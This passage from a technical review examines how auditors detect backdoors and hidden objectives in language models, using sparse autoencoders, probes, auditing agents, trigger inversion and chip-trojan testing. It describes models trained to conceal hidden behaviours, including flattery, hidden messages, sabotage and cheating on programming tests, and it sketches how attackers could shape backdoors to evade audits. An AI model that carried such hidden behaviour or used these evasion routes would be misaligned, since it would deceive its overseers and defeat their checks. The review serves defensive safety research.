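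Splitting also weakens the intervention step. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas inside language models, avoids ablation because ablation often gives false negatives. Other entries may carry the same information, or the model may recover it from another token. So an auditor who ablates a suspicious entry and sees no change can't rule out that the entry is part of a hidden computation.

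The dictionary's entries also depend on chance. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. When trained on the same web text, the two dictionaries shared 54 per cent of their entries for GPT-2 but only 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The runs used at most 150 million tokens, so longer training might raise these figures. Training several dictionaries would still help an auditor, since a suspicious entry in one may be missing from another.

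### Signals that don't follow a direction

SAEs rely on the assumption that each feature has its own direction and that features add up. Engels and colleagues cite exceptions, including circular features in Mistral and Llama models and "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for non-linear structure in a three-billion-parameter model. Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 entries, then a second network to predict the dictionary's reconstruction error from those entries and from products of pairs of them. The second network reduced the error by 23 per cent, but the products accounted for less than 5 per cent of that reduction. Most of the recovered structure was therefore linear, and a better dictionary might have found it.

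One of the combined features seemed to affect the model's choice of words, depending on whether the text was formal and emotional. The evidence is thin because the p-value was 0.027 and the feature was picked from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these conditions. So non-linear signals exist, but it is a guess that an attacker could run a backdoor on them.

### Entries that match a concept but never fire

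An auditor can also find an SAE entry whose direction matches a concept but which doesn't fire when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured how often this happens in a toy network whose true features were known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 neurons and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 entries on this network and matched each of the 22 features to the entry with the closest direction. Each feature was then presented alone to check whether its entry fired.

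Two directions usually count as a match if their similarity is at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Bal compared a good dictionary with a deliberately poor one and later repeated the experiment with tighter control of random variation. For GPT-2 Small, where nobody knows the true features, Bal used 83 hand-written concepts and lowered the threshold to 0.5.

| Dictionary | Matches | Entry never fired |
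|---|---|---|
| Good, first run | 22 | 2 |
| Poor, first run, including matches below 0.90 | 22 | 17 |
| Good, repeat | 22 | 2 |
| Poor, repeat | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 1 |

The abstract gives a failure rate of up to 77 per cent among features that meet the standard. That rate comes from the 17 failures out of 22, but the 22 include matches below 0.90, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above 0.90. The repeat gives a fairer figure for the poor dictionary, 3 out of 18, or 17 per cent. The GPT-2 result is based on a single failure, so it can't give a reliable rate.

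In the good dictionary, both failures have the same cause. Two features lie in opposite directions, say (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the matched entry points along (1, 0). When the second feature is present, the entry's reading is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Bal's similarity measure ignored the sign, so this entry counted as an almost perfect match for both features. Checking the sign would have exposed the mistake. Another entry may have fired for the second feature.

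Steering through the same entries worked, though. When Bal pushed them in the negative direction, the missed features moved about 200 and 300 times as much as the others did on average. An entry that works for steering may therefore not work for monitoring. Bal recommends testing each entry for the auditor's intended use, and again whenever someone retrains the SAE.

### From features to computations

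Even a perfect dictionary of features would leave out the connections between them. Suppose the trigger from the earlier example, a mention of a bank and a date after 2027, makes a model write insecure code. The dictionary could have accurate entries for banks, dates and insecure code, but a clean model would have all of these features too. The backdoor is the connection between them, which is in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that activations are the results of computations that the parameters carry out. If a later layer combines the two conditions, a dictionary for an earlier layer will show only two harmless-looking features.

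Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the connections. They train transcoders, which are sparse substitutes that imitate what a layer does to its input instead of just reproducing its activations. They then draw a graph of which entries influenced which others on a particular prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder computes its answer differently from the original layer, which makes it hard to relate the transcoder to the real weights. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, have also been difficult to cover. Because each graph describes a single prompt, an auditor won't see a dormant backdoor in it unless that prompt contains the trigger.

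Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. An early version needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) improved on it but still used small models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them for each token. Removing any combination of the others should barely change the output, even if an adversary picks the combination. The method allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which the model used about 10,000 on ordinary text and about 205 on an average token.

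The method is still far from ready for an audit of a large model. A nine-billion-parameter model, such as the one in *Beyond Token Scale*, is more than 130 times as large as the one Bushnaq and colleagues tested. When they kept only the pieces that each token supposedly needed, their model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. They also searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would harm the model's output. The removals found in 20 search steps did limited damage, but those found in 320 steps changed the output drastically.

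Parameter decomposition has one advantage for finding dormant backdoors, because a backdoor's weights are there whether or not it fires. The pieces and a leftover term add up exactly to the model's weights in the matrices the method covers, so a backdoor in those matrices must be somewhere in the sum. But the method identifies which pieces matter by running the model on ordinary text. A dormant backdoor would probably end up in the leftover term or among the roughly 29,000 unused pieces, with no examples from which to label it. A large unused piece might be suspicious in itself, but rare, innocent knowledge could look the same.

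### Dormant models and running models

A backdoor has to detect its trigger and change the output, which is a good reply to several of these objections. If the next layer can detect the trigger signal, so can an observer who knows how to read it. A reliable trigger signal also has to be several times stronger than the interference from other active features. Spreading the signal over many entries, or leaving it in the reconstruction error, makes it harder to recognise but doesn't remove it.

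This only helps while the backdoor is active. A dormant backdoor may produce no signal on ordinary text, in which case no dictionary of activations can reveal it, however large. The auditor then has to find the trigger, examine the weights, or compare the model with a clean copy, perhaps by training a dictionary on the difference between the two.

An auditor who monitors a running model doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker supplies it. The monitor might not need an SAE entry for the trigger either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes using SAEs to flag inputs that differ from the training data, as an input containing an unusual trigger would. But *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* warns that SAE training doesn't calibrate when entries should fire on unfamiliar data, so such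 flags could be unreliable. The payload may be easier to spot than the trigger, since a payload such as insecure code is common enough in ordinary text to have its own entries.

False alarms are a serious problem for any monitor of this kind. If it flags one ordinary token in a million and the trigger appears once in a billion tokens, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real trigger. Bal would use SAE signals only to select cases for closer review, alongside separate checks on the model's output. That review may come too late if the payload is a single command, unless the system holds the command back until someone checks it.

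## What have feature-level audits found when a backdoor was planted?

Researchers who plant a backdoor and search with its trigger can usually find SAE features that respond to it. Audits by people or AI agents who don't know what they are looking for have had mixed results, and their success has seldom depended on SAEs.

### The TrojAI experiment

Reese and colleagues directly tested whether SAEs learn a feature for a planted trojan. They used two models that answer questions about a passage, both based on RoBERTa, an older language model. One was clean, and the other had a trojan that made it give the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. They trained one SAE with 16,384 entries on each of the twelve layers. Many entries looked sensible, with some firing on words for quantities and others on words for music and other media.

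If an SAE had learned a trojan feature, the trigger should change which entries are active in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. The team collected Wikipedia passages containing the trigger "playfully", passages containing the similarly common control word "talkative", and a random sample of passages. They looked only at entries active on neutral words, such as years and city names, to reduce the effect of differences in subject matter. For each pair of collections, they calculated the overlap, defined as the number of entries active in both divided by the number active in either.

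In several layers, triggered and ordinary passages overlapped less in the poisoned model than in the clean one, as the team had hoped. But collections without the trigger also overlapped less with each other in the poisoned model, so the trojan can't have been the reason. The team could not conclude that the SAEs had learned a trojan feature, but said SAEs might still be able to learn one.

The test would probably have missed a single trojan feature anyway. Suppose 500 entries fire on the neutral words in both collections, and one more fires only when the trigger is present. The overlap is then 500/501, or 0.998, and small differences between the passages could easily hide a change of 0.002. An entry that fired on the word "playfully" itself would not have counted. With only one poisoned model and one clean one, it is also hard to distinguish the trojan's effects from ordinary variation between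 models.

### Probes trained on the trigger

The TrojAI team had better results with linear probes, which need labelled examples and so require the auditor to know the trigger. They used 40 language models, some with several trojans. Each trojan's trigger and payload were fixed phrases. For each trojan, they recorded the activation vector at the last token of many inputs, after every layer. They set the probe's direction to the difference between the average vector for inputs that set off the trojan and the average for the rest.

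A probe's ROC-AUC is the chance that it scores a random input that sets off the trojan higher than a random input that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the best layer for each trojan, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993.

A probe could do well just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so the team repeated the experiment with that word added to the clean inputs. The probes then did no better than guessing before the first layer, but the results for the best layers hardly changed. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so most of these models seem to detect the whole trigger early.

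The mean depended most on how the trojan had been trained. It was 0.998 when the payload always came directly after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when the payload came at a random later point. Part of this gap may be due to the labels. An input counted as positive only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a triggered input whose payload came later counted as negative, even if the model had detected the trigger.

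The probes show that these trojans leave a readable signal in the activations. An SAE could in principle have a feature for that signal, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone could find the right direction without triggered examples.

### SAE entries for a known trigger

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) did find such entries. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with two harmless backdoors. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English prompt in French, and a similar phrase switches it to German. The triggers were already in the models' initial training text.

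Antoun and colleagues selected entries by comparing prompts that ended in the trigger with two sets of controls: ordinary requests for a translation into French, and random training text without triggers. The translation requests help rule out entries that simply represent French. The researchers ranked the entries by F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts that an entry fires on with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. The score is 1 only if the entry fires on every triggered prompt and never on the controls.

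The best score depended on how often the trigger appeared in the SAE's training text. In the model with eight billion parameters, when about 1 per cent of that text was triggered, the best dictionary entries at layer 15 scored 1.0. At 0.02 per cent, the rate in the model's own training mixture, the best French entry still scored 0.95, but that was the best of many runs with different settings. The median run reached only 0.32. An auditor who trained only one dictionary could easily have missed this trigger, even though one example in 5,000 is far more common than the once-in-a-billion trigger considered earlier.

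Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without any triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. The best dictionary entries still had F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers used triggered prompts to find these entries. A real auditor would have to search tens of thousands of entries without F1 scores to rank them.

When the researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from two of these trigger-free SAEs, triggered prompts produced French only 16 per cent of the time and never produced German. The original activations carried the backdoor, so the missing part must have been in the reconstruction error. The same two SAEs had features that could switch more than 90 per cent of clean prompts to French or German when the researchers steered with them. The SAEs had therefore captured how the model writes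 in another language but lost much of the link from the trigger to that behaviour.

An entry that detects the trigger perfectly may not control the payload. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. At layer 15, SAEs trained on either output or on the residual stream had entries with a score of 1.0, but ablating or steering with entries for the two outputs had little effect. In the residual stream, ablating a set of entries cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82 per cent to 3 per cent, and steering with one entry produced French for 89 per cent of clean prompts. For German, ablation worked just as well, but steering almost never worked, perhaps because the models had seen little German in training.

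### Do the same entries work for other backdoors?

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether having studied other backdoors helps an auditor who doesn't know a model's trigger. They started with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one that unlocks harmful answers, one that makes the model useless without a password, and one that inserts "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each, they ran 100 triggered prompts through both the backdoored model and its clean original, then listed the ten SAE entries whose average activity differed most between the two. Five entries appeared on at least two of the three lists.

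They then suppressed each of these entries in four backdoors they had not used for the selection. The two most effective entries reduced the attack success rate as follows.

| Unseen backdoor | Reduction with entry 33881 | Reduction with entry 25828 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 44% | 100% |
| Gives unsafe advice to users in one country | 79% | 81% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
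| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 5% |

This is good evidence that different backdoors share some internal mechanisms. But the best entry to suppress varies between backdoors, and someone who doesn't know the backdoor can't identify that entry in advance. Transfer was weakest when the attacker had edited the weights directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten SAE entries, using only the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.78 for the smallest model to 0.66 for the largest, although the two larger models also had smaller SAE dictionaries. On the largest Qwen3 model, a general probe for misaligned behaviour did slightly better, at 0.70.

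If the classifier's scores for triggered and clean prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.8 means that a threshold flagging 1 per cent of clean prompts catches only about 13 per cent of triggered ones. The classifier also detects triggered prompts rather than backdoored models, so it can't find a dormant backdoor.

Some backdoors also blend into ordinary features more than others, according to *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared two ways of poisoning a classifier's training data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the target. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. The researchers ran clean and poisoned models on clean and triggered inputs and examined the 60 SAE entries that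 contributed most to the change in the answer.

In the dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these entries were active mainly when a poisoned model received a triggered input. One averaged a strength of 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 otherwise. In the clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 entries followed this pattern, and 23 to 26 were active on normal inputs too. The strength of one of these mixed entries might rise from about 28 to 53 when the trigger appears. An auditor reading its label would see an ordinary feature, and its strength would look unusual only on a triggered input.

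Zeng and colleagues then tried a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They found the entries whose activity on suspicious inputs differed most from their activity on clean ones, and held them at the values they have in a clean base model. This usually cut the attack success rate from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent on two of the three datasets. These results somewhat overstate what a defender could achieve, because the researchers reported the lowest success rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy, and a defender couldn't measure that rate. The method also needs suspicious inputs, so it is better suited to monitoring a running model than to auditing a dormant one.

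Both this defence and the search by Mahmoud and colleagues require a clean copy of the model. With one, auditors can also train a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that one entry in such a dictionary singled out triggered inputs.

### Audits without the answer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the reward models used in its training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' tools included SAEs, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success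 partly to inspecting active entries. But an objective like this can affect answers to many kinds of prompt, so it is easier to notice than a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit, by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the situation. One makes the model praise everything if the user is a researcher at Anthropic, and another makes it hide messages in its output when the context suggests that it is writing training data. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours.

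The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, made ten guesses after each investigation, and succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, a black-box one that needs no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many text fragments for the target to continue. The next two best tools, at 53 and 52 per cent, also generated many varied prompts.

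SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of training, though they did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. On that model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

The SAE tool was at a disadvantage in finding backdoor-like behaviours because it showed the agent the features that were active on 50 generic prompts. Such prompts may never trigger a behaviour that appears only in a special situation. None of the tools that read or changed the model's internals helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The best black-box tool for this behaviour made the target write messages as if it were the user. The target then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led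 the agent to identify the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

Useful evidence from an SAE didn't always lead the auditing agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up on this evidence.

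Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sabotaging models were not trained to conceal this, so the result gives little reassurance about a model that hides its behaviour.

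### Which features does the model use?

The results may be poor because SAEs show what a model represents rather than how it uses that information. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 versions of a small language model that each make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The input lists ten facts, for example about a car, and the rule uses one to four of them. An AI agent sees ten of the model's decisions and has to predict others.

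The agent was right 75.0 per cent of the time without explanations from the model and 74.9 per cent of the time with descriptions of the most relevant SAE entries. The best method, which traced how strongly each part of the input affected the decision, raised accuracy to 79.7 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether each method's scores could separate the facts that the rule used from those it ignored. Methods based on tracing influence had an AUC above 0.79, while SAE scores were no better than chance. The network has to represent a car's colour whether or not the rule depends on it, and the same is true of the bank and date features in the earlier trigger example.

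*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for behaviours that nobody had planted. AI agents predicted whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. SAEs and two other tools that read activations did not improve their predictions over seeing the conversation alone. In one example, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because of the names of two variables, but in only one of 30 after the variables were renamed.

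The agents in this study were much stronger than the one in AuditBench. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings made no difference. This makes it less likely that a better auditor alone would make these tools useful, although predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour.

### How the behaviour got into the model

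In AuditBench, the result of an audit depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. The rate fell to 22.2 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and whose training also penalised confessions directly. On these harder models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

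Some behaviours may have been stronger after one kind of training than after another. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Their comparison therefore uses other tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

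With activation oracles, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models that had learned it directly, and 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating another quirky model's answers. The rate was 10.8 per cent when Szablewski and colleagues had worked the quirk into one stage of a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. They suggest that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that make the quirk easier to find.

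This matters for most of the positive results above, because researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on examples of it. The backdoors in Gaperon are an exception because they come from the initial training. A real attacker with access to the full training process could probably plant a behaviour that is harder to find than those in typical test models, even without trying to evade a particular audit.

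### Backdoors designed for superposed capacity

The attackers in these experiments trained on triggered examples or edited weights, but did not choose where the network would represent the backdoor, so none of the experiments tested one deliberately placed in superposed capacity. No published experiment appears to have run a feature-level audit on a backdoor designed to share neurons with many other features and to lie along directions that avoid the main entries of an SAE.

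Ordinary training may produce some of this sharing by itself. Antoun and colleagues describe earlier work on Gaperon that found the triggers reuse the model's existing language components instead of forming a separate circuit. In the middle layers of the larger model, the French trigger's signal also travels along directions that ordinary language probes don't detect. The clean-label backdoors also rely heavily on features with normal uses. Neither study measured how many features share the neurons involved, so the results can't show whether superposition makes a backdoor hard to find.

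SAEs for many open models are public, so an attacker could check a backdoor against the same dictionaries as the auditor and retrain it if a feature stood out. No attacker in these tests did this. Zeng and colleagues warn that attackers might spread a backdoor over less noticeable features, and Mahmoud and colleagues point to work in which models learned to hide their activations from monitors that were new to them. A fair test would compare a backdoor designed to avoid SAEs with an ordinary one that has the same trigger, payload and attack success rate, and would withhold the trigger from the auditors. It would also include many clean models, because most of these studies report little about how often an audit would wrongly flag one.

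## Can testing with rare inputs find the trigger?

An auditor who happened to enter the right trigger would see the payload without inspecting any features. So an alternative to a feature-level audit is to try many inputs and watch for misbehaviour. Chip engineers use the same idea in logic testing, and they know fairly precisely why the naive version fails.

### Why random patterns miss the trigger

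Suppose a trojan's AND gate has four input wires, and each carries its rare value on 5 per cent of random test patterns. If the wires are independent, all four carry their rare values at once on one pattern in 160,000 (0.05⁴). With eight such wires, this happens on one pattern in about 26 billion, and a machine that applies a million patterns a second would take about seven hours per chip to apply that many.

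Wires in a real circuit are rarely independent. Two rare signals with a common cause occur together more often than independent signals would. Some pairs never occur together, so even the attacker couldn't activate a trigger that requires both.

Writing a separate test for every possible trigger is also impractical. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) estimated that a small benchmark circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers with up to four inputs.

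### Making every rare signal occur a thousand times

MERO targets individual rare signals instead. It simulates the clean design on a large set of random patterns and lists the wires that seldom take one of their two values. It then ranks the patterns by how many rare values each produces and works down the ranking, flipping one input bit at a time and keeping each flip that produces more rare values. A pattern joins the final test set if it sets a listed wire to its rare value and that wire has not yet taken that value N times. The process stops when every wire on the list has reached N, which was 1,000 in most experiments.

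If each wire takes its rare value with probability p, random testing needs about N/p patterns to produce that value N times. Over those patterns, a trigger with q independent inputs fires about N × p^(q−1) times. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.2, a four-input trigger fires about 8 times, but an eight-input trigger has only about a 1 in 80 chance of firing. MERO should do somewhat better than random testing because it favours patterns that set many wires to their rare values at once.

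Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmark circuits with thousands of randomly placed trojans in each. They compared it with 100,000 random patterns and with the standard tests for manufacturing defects.

| Test patterns | Two-input triggers fired | Four-input triggers fired | Four-input trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defect tests | 74.6% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| Random | 98.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
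| MERO | 99.4% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

The last column is lower because a trojan can activate without its effect reaching an output. MERO used 14,534 patterns on average, 85 per cent fewer than the random set, so it reduced test time more than it improved coverage. Random patterns did this well partly because any value that occurred up to 20 per cent of the time counted as rare.

The method does not scale well. It activated only 0.2 per cent of the triggers on a MIPS processor, according to a result cited in *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022).

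### Firing many rare signals together

Gohil and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Their program starts with one rare wire and keeps adding others, as long as some input can set all of them to their rare values at once. The reward is the square of the number of wires in the set. A solver then finds an input pattern for each of the largest sets.

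The largest set reported for the MIPS processor had 53 wires, so a single pattern fires any of the 292,825 four-input triggers that an attacker could build from them. It also fires every eight-input or twelve-input trigger built from the same wires. This probably explains why coverage held steady on the circuit where Gohil and colleagues tried wider triggers.

On four benchmark circuits, each with 100 random four-input trojans, the method activated 95.75 per cent of the triggers, compared with 27.75 per cent for random patterns. On the MIPS processor it activated 97 per cent with 1,304 patterns, while 25,000 random patterns activated none. An older method, TARMAC, activated all the triggers but needed 25,000 patterns. The headline 169-fold reduction in test length is an average dominated by two circuits, and the median reduction was about 1.6-fold.

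Both MERO and DETERRENT need the clean design, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, instead used the design of an open-source processor. They had a language model write short programs that cause rare events in it, such as a misaligned memory access. They then ran the programs on another processor with the same instruction set, treating it as a black box. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83 per cent. Each event is only a single trigger condition. For triggers that need a sequence of events, coverage ranged from about 60 to nearly 100 per cent in different parts of the processor.

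These figures describe trojans placed at random. An attacker who can run the same test generator can choose a trigger that its patterns miss, and can add a counter. With twenty memory cells, the counter can delay the payload until the rare condition has occurred a million times. MERO fired most triggers with counters of up to 32 states, but Jain and colleagues conclude that logic tests can't detect counter-based trojans, or analog ones, in which a capacitor slowly charges while a nearby wire switches rapidly. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) notes that even newer test generators can run for a long time and still miss the rarest cases.

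### Logic that no test has used

If the tests don't trigger the trojan, engineers can look for parts of the design that the tests didn't exercise. The simplest check is whether every line has run, but an attacker can easily get around it. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two control bits. Signal X is the good signal if the first bit is 0 and the attack signal if it is 1. Signal Y depends on the second bit in the same way. The circuit outputs X if the first bit is 0 and Y if it is 1. Tests with the bits at 00, 01 and 10 run every branch and output the good signal each time, but 11 outputs the attack signal.

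Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), looks for logic that never affects an output during testing. In the example, the output equals the good signal in all three tests. UCI flags the logic between the two because a plain wire would have given the same results in those tests.

Test suites are never complete, so UCI also flags legitimate logic that the tests miss. Hicks and colleagues therefore built a system that replaces the flagged logic with a circuit that raises an alert whenever the removed logic would have acted. Software then carries out the instruction in another way, so a false alarm slows the processor somewhat but doesn't break it. The system stopped all three attacks they tried, though other researchers later designed malicious circuits that UCI misses.

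FANCI (2013) searches for triggers without running tests. For each wire, it estimates how often flipping one of the inputs would change the wire's value. For example, an input to an eight-input AND gate affects the output only when the other seven inputs are all 1, which is one of their 128 possible combinations. An input with so little influence suggests a trigger, but harmless logic can have such inputs too. In a display controller with 70,162 gates and a five-gate trojan, FANCI flagged 706 gates.

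For a neural network, the nearest equivalent would be to flag neurons that no test activates. This could expose a backdoor in idle neurons, but it fails when computations share neurons. In the earlier design for computing ANDs, each of 10,000 neurons connects to about 50 of 1,000 inputs and becomes active when any two of them are on. About 7,000 random tests with two inputs on would probably activate every neuron, but they would cover less than 2 per cent of the 499,500 input pairs. A trigger could easily be among the untested pairs even though no neuron would be flagged.

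The auditor would have to measure coverage over combinations of features instead, and a layer with a million features has about 500 billion pairs. A version of FANCI for networks would probably flag too much. A trigger detector has almost no effect on the output for most inputs, but the same is true of a model's knowledge of a small village or an obscure chemical.

### Following the gradient

A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 3 × 10²³ forms, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about ten billion years. The search can be even larger for chips. Hicks and colleagues mention triggers that activate only on one particular 128-bit value, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

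But a partly correct input can reveal more in a network than in a chip. An eight-input AND gate outputs 0 whether seven of its inputs are right or none are. A network works with continuous numbers, so a partly correct input may make the payload slightly more likely. One backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input number would affect the output.

Trigger inversion uses the gradient to work backwards from a suspected payload to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the auditor picks a target label t and collects some clean pictures. The unknowns are a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. Stamping them on a picture x gives (1 − m)x + mp. The auditor then adjusts m and p, step by step along the gradient, to minimise the average over the pictures of

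L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|.

Here f is the network, and L is large when the answer is not t. The term |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. Without this penalty, the search could paste a full picture of the target over every input.

The auditor repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose that 39 of a classifier's 40 labels need masks of at least 80 pixels, and one needs only 9. The auditor would suspect a backdoor for that label, because changing so few pixels is enough to make the classifier assign it to any picture. Neural Cleanse (2019), a well-known detector, works this way.

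According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. But it needs far more computing power than weight analysis, the programme's other main approach.

A search can find a trigger that works but differs from the one the attacker planted. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, ran a competition on image classifiers that tested detection and reconstruction separately. They trained the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones and to respond only to the exact trigger. On such networks, Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of 0.74 for detection, while the best team reached 0.9998. The best team at predicting the attacker's target label was right 98.6 per cent of the time.

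Locating the trigger was much harder. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they covered together, and the winner averaged 28.4 per cent. If two patches of equal size had this score, about 44 per cent of each would overlap the other. The teams also developed their methods on hundreds of labelled networks made in the same way as the test networks, which an auditor with one suspicious model would not have.

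### Inverting a language model

Text makes the search harder because tokens are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. One workaround is to let each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, follow the gradient on the weights, and gradually force each mixture towards a single token. The search may find mixtures that work well but stop working once single tokens replace them.

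The auditor also has to choose a payload. For a classifier, the auditor can go through a short list of labels, but a language model's payload could be any text, or a loosely defined category such as "code with a security flaw". Reese and colleagues point out that the trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, rather than a fixed string, and conclude that traditional detection is impractical for language models.

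An attacker can also reduce the hints by raising a neuron's threshold, which, as described earlier, cuts false alarms but misses a few triggers. Below the threshold, a ReLU outputs exactly zero and passes back a gradient of zero, so a nearly correct trigger that stays below it looks no better than a wrong one. Other paths through the network may still give a hint, unless the attacker protects the trigger with cryptography.

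### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most detection research uses backdoors that nearly always work when the trigger appears. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, ran a competition in which teams that built their own trojaned networks had to reach an attack success rate above 97 per cent.

Backdoors with a low success rate are probably harder for trigger inversion to find. It typically searches for one input that produces the payload across a whole batch of prompts. If a backdoor works only 20 per cent of the time, even its true trigger fails on most of the batch, so the search may discard it. Chip testers have a milder form of this problem, since some of the trojans that MERO triggered had no visible effect.

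A weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker who has only one chance, but many attackers could try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts that a clean model learns from its training data, are a serious source of false alarms for trigger inversion. If a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, a search for the smallest patch that makes it label other animals as cows could well produce a grassy texture. Like a planted trigger, this patch would be unusually small and work on many pictures. The search can't distinguish the two because it tests only how the model responds to the patch, not how the model learned that response.

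Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor investigating a supplier for sabotage would be accusing an innocent company, but one deciding whether to use the classifier would have found a real weakness. Reese and colleagues say that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear, and that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

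Chips have no close equivalent of this problem. UCI also flags innocent circuits, but a processor's specification defines the correct behaviour, whereas no specification defines how much grass in an image should count as evidence of a cow.

### Searching inside the model for the trigger

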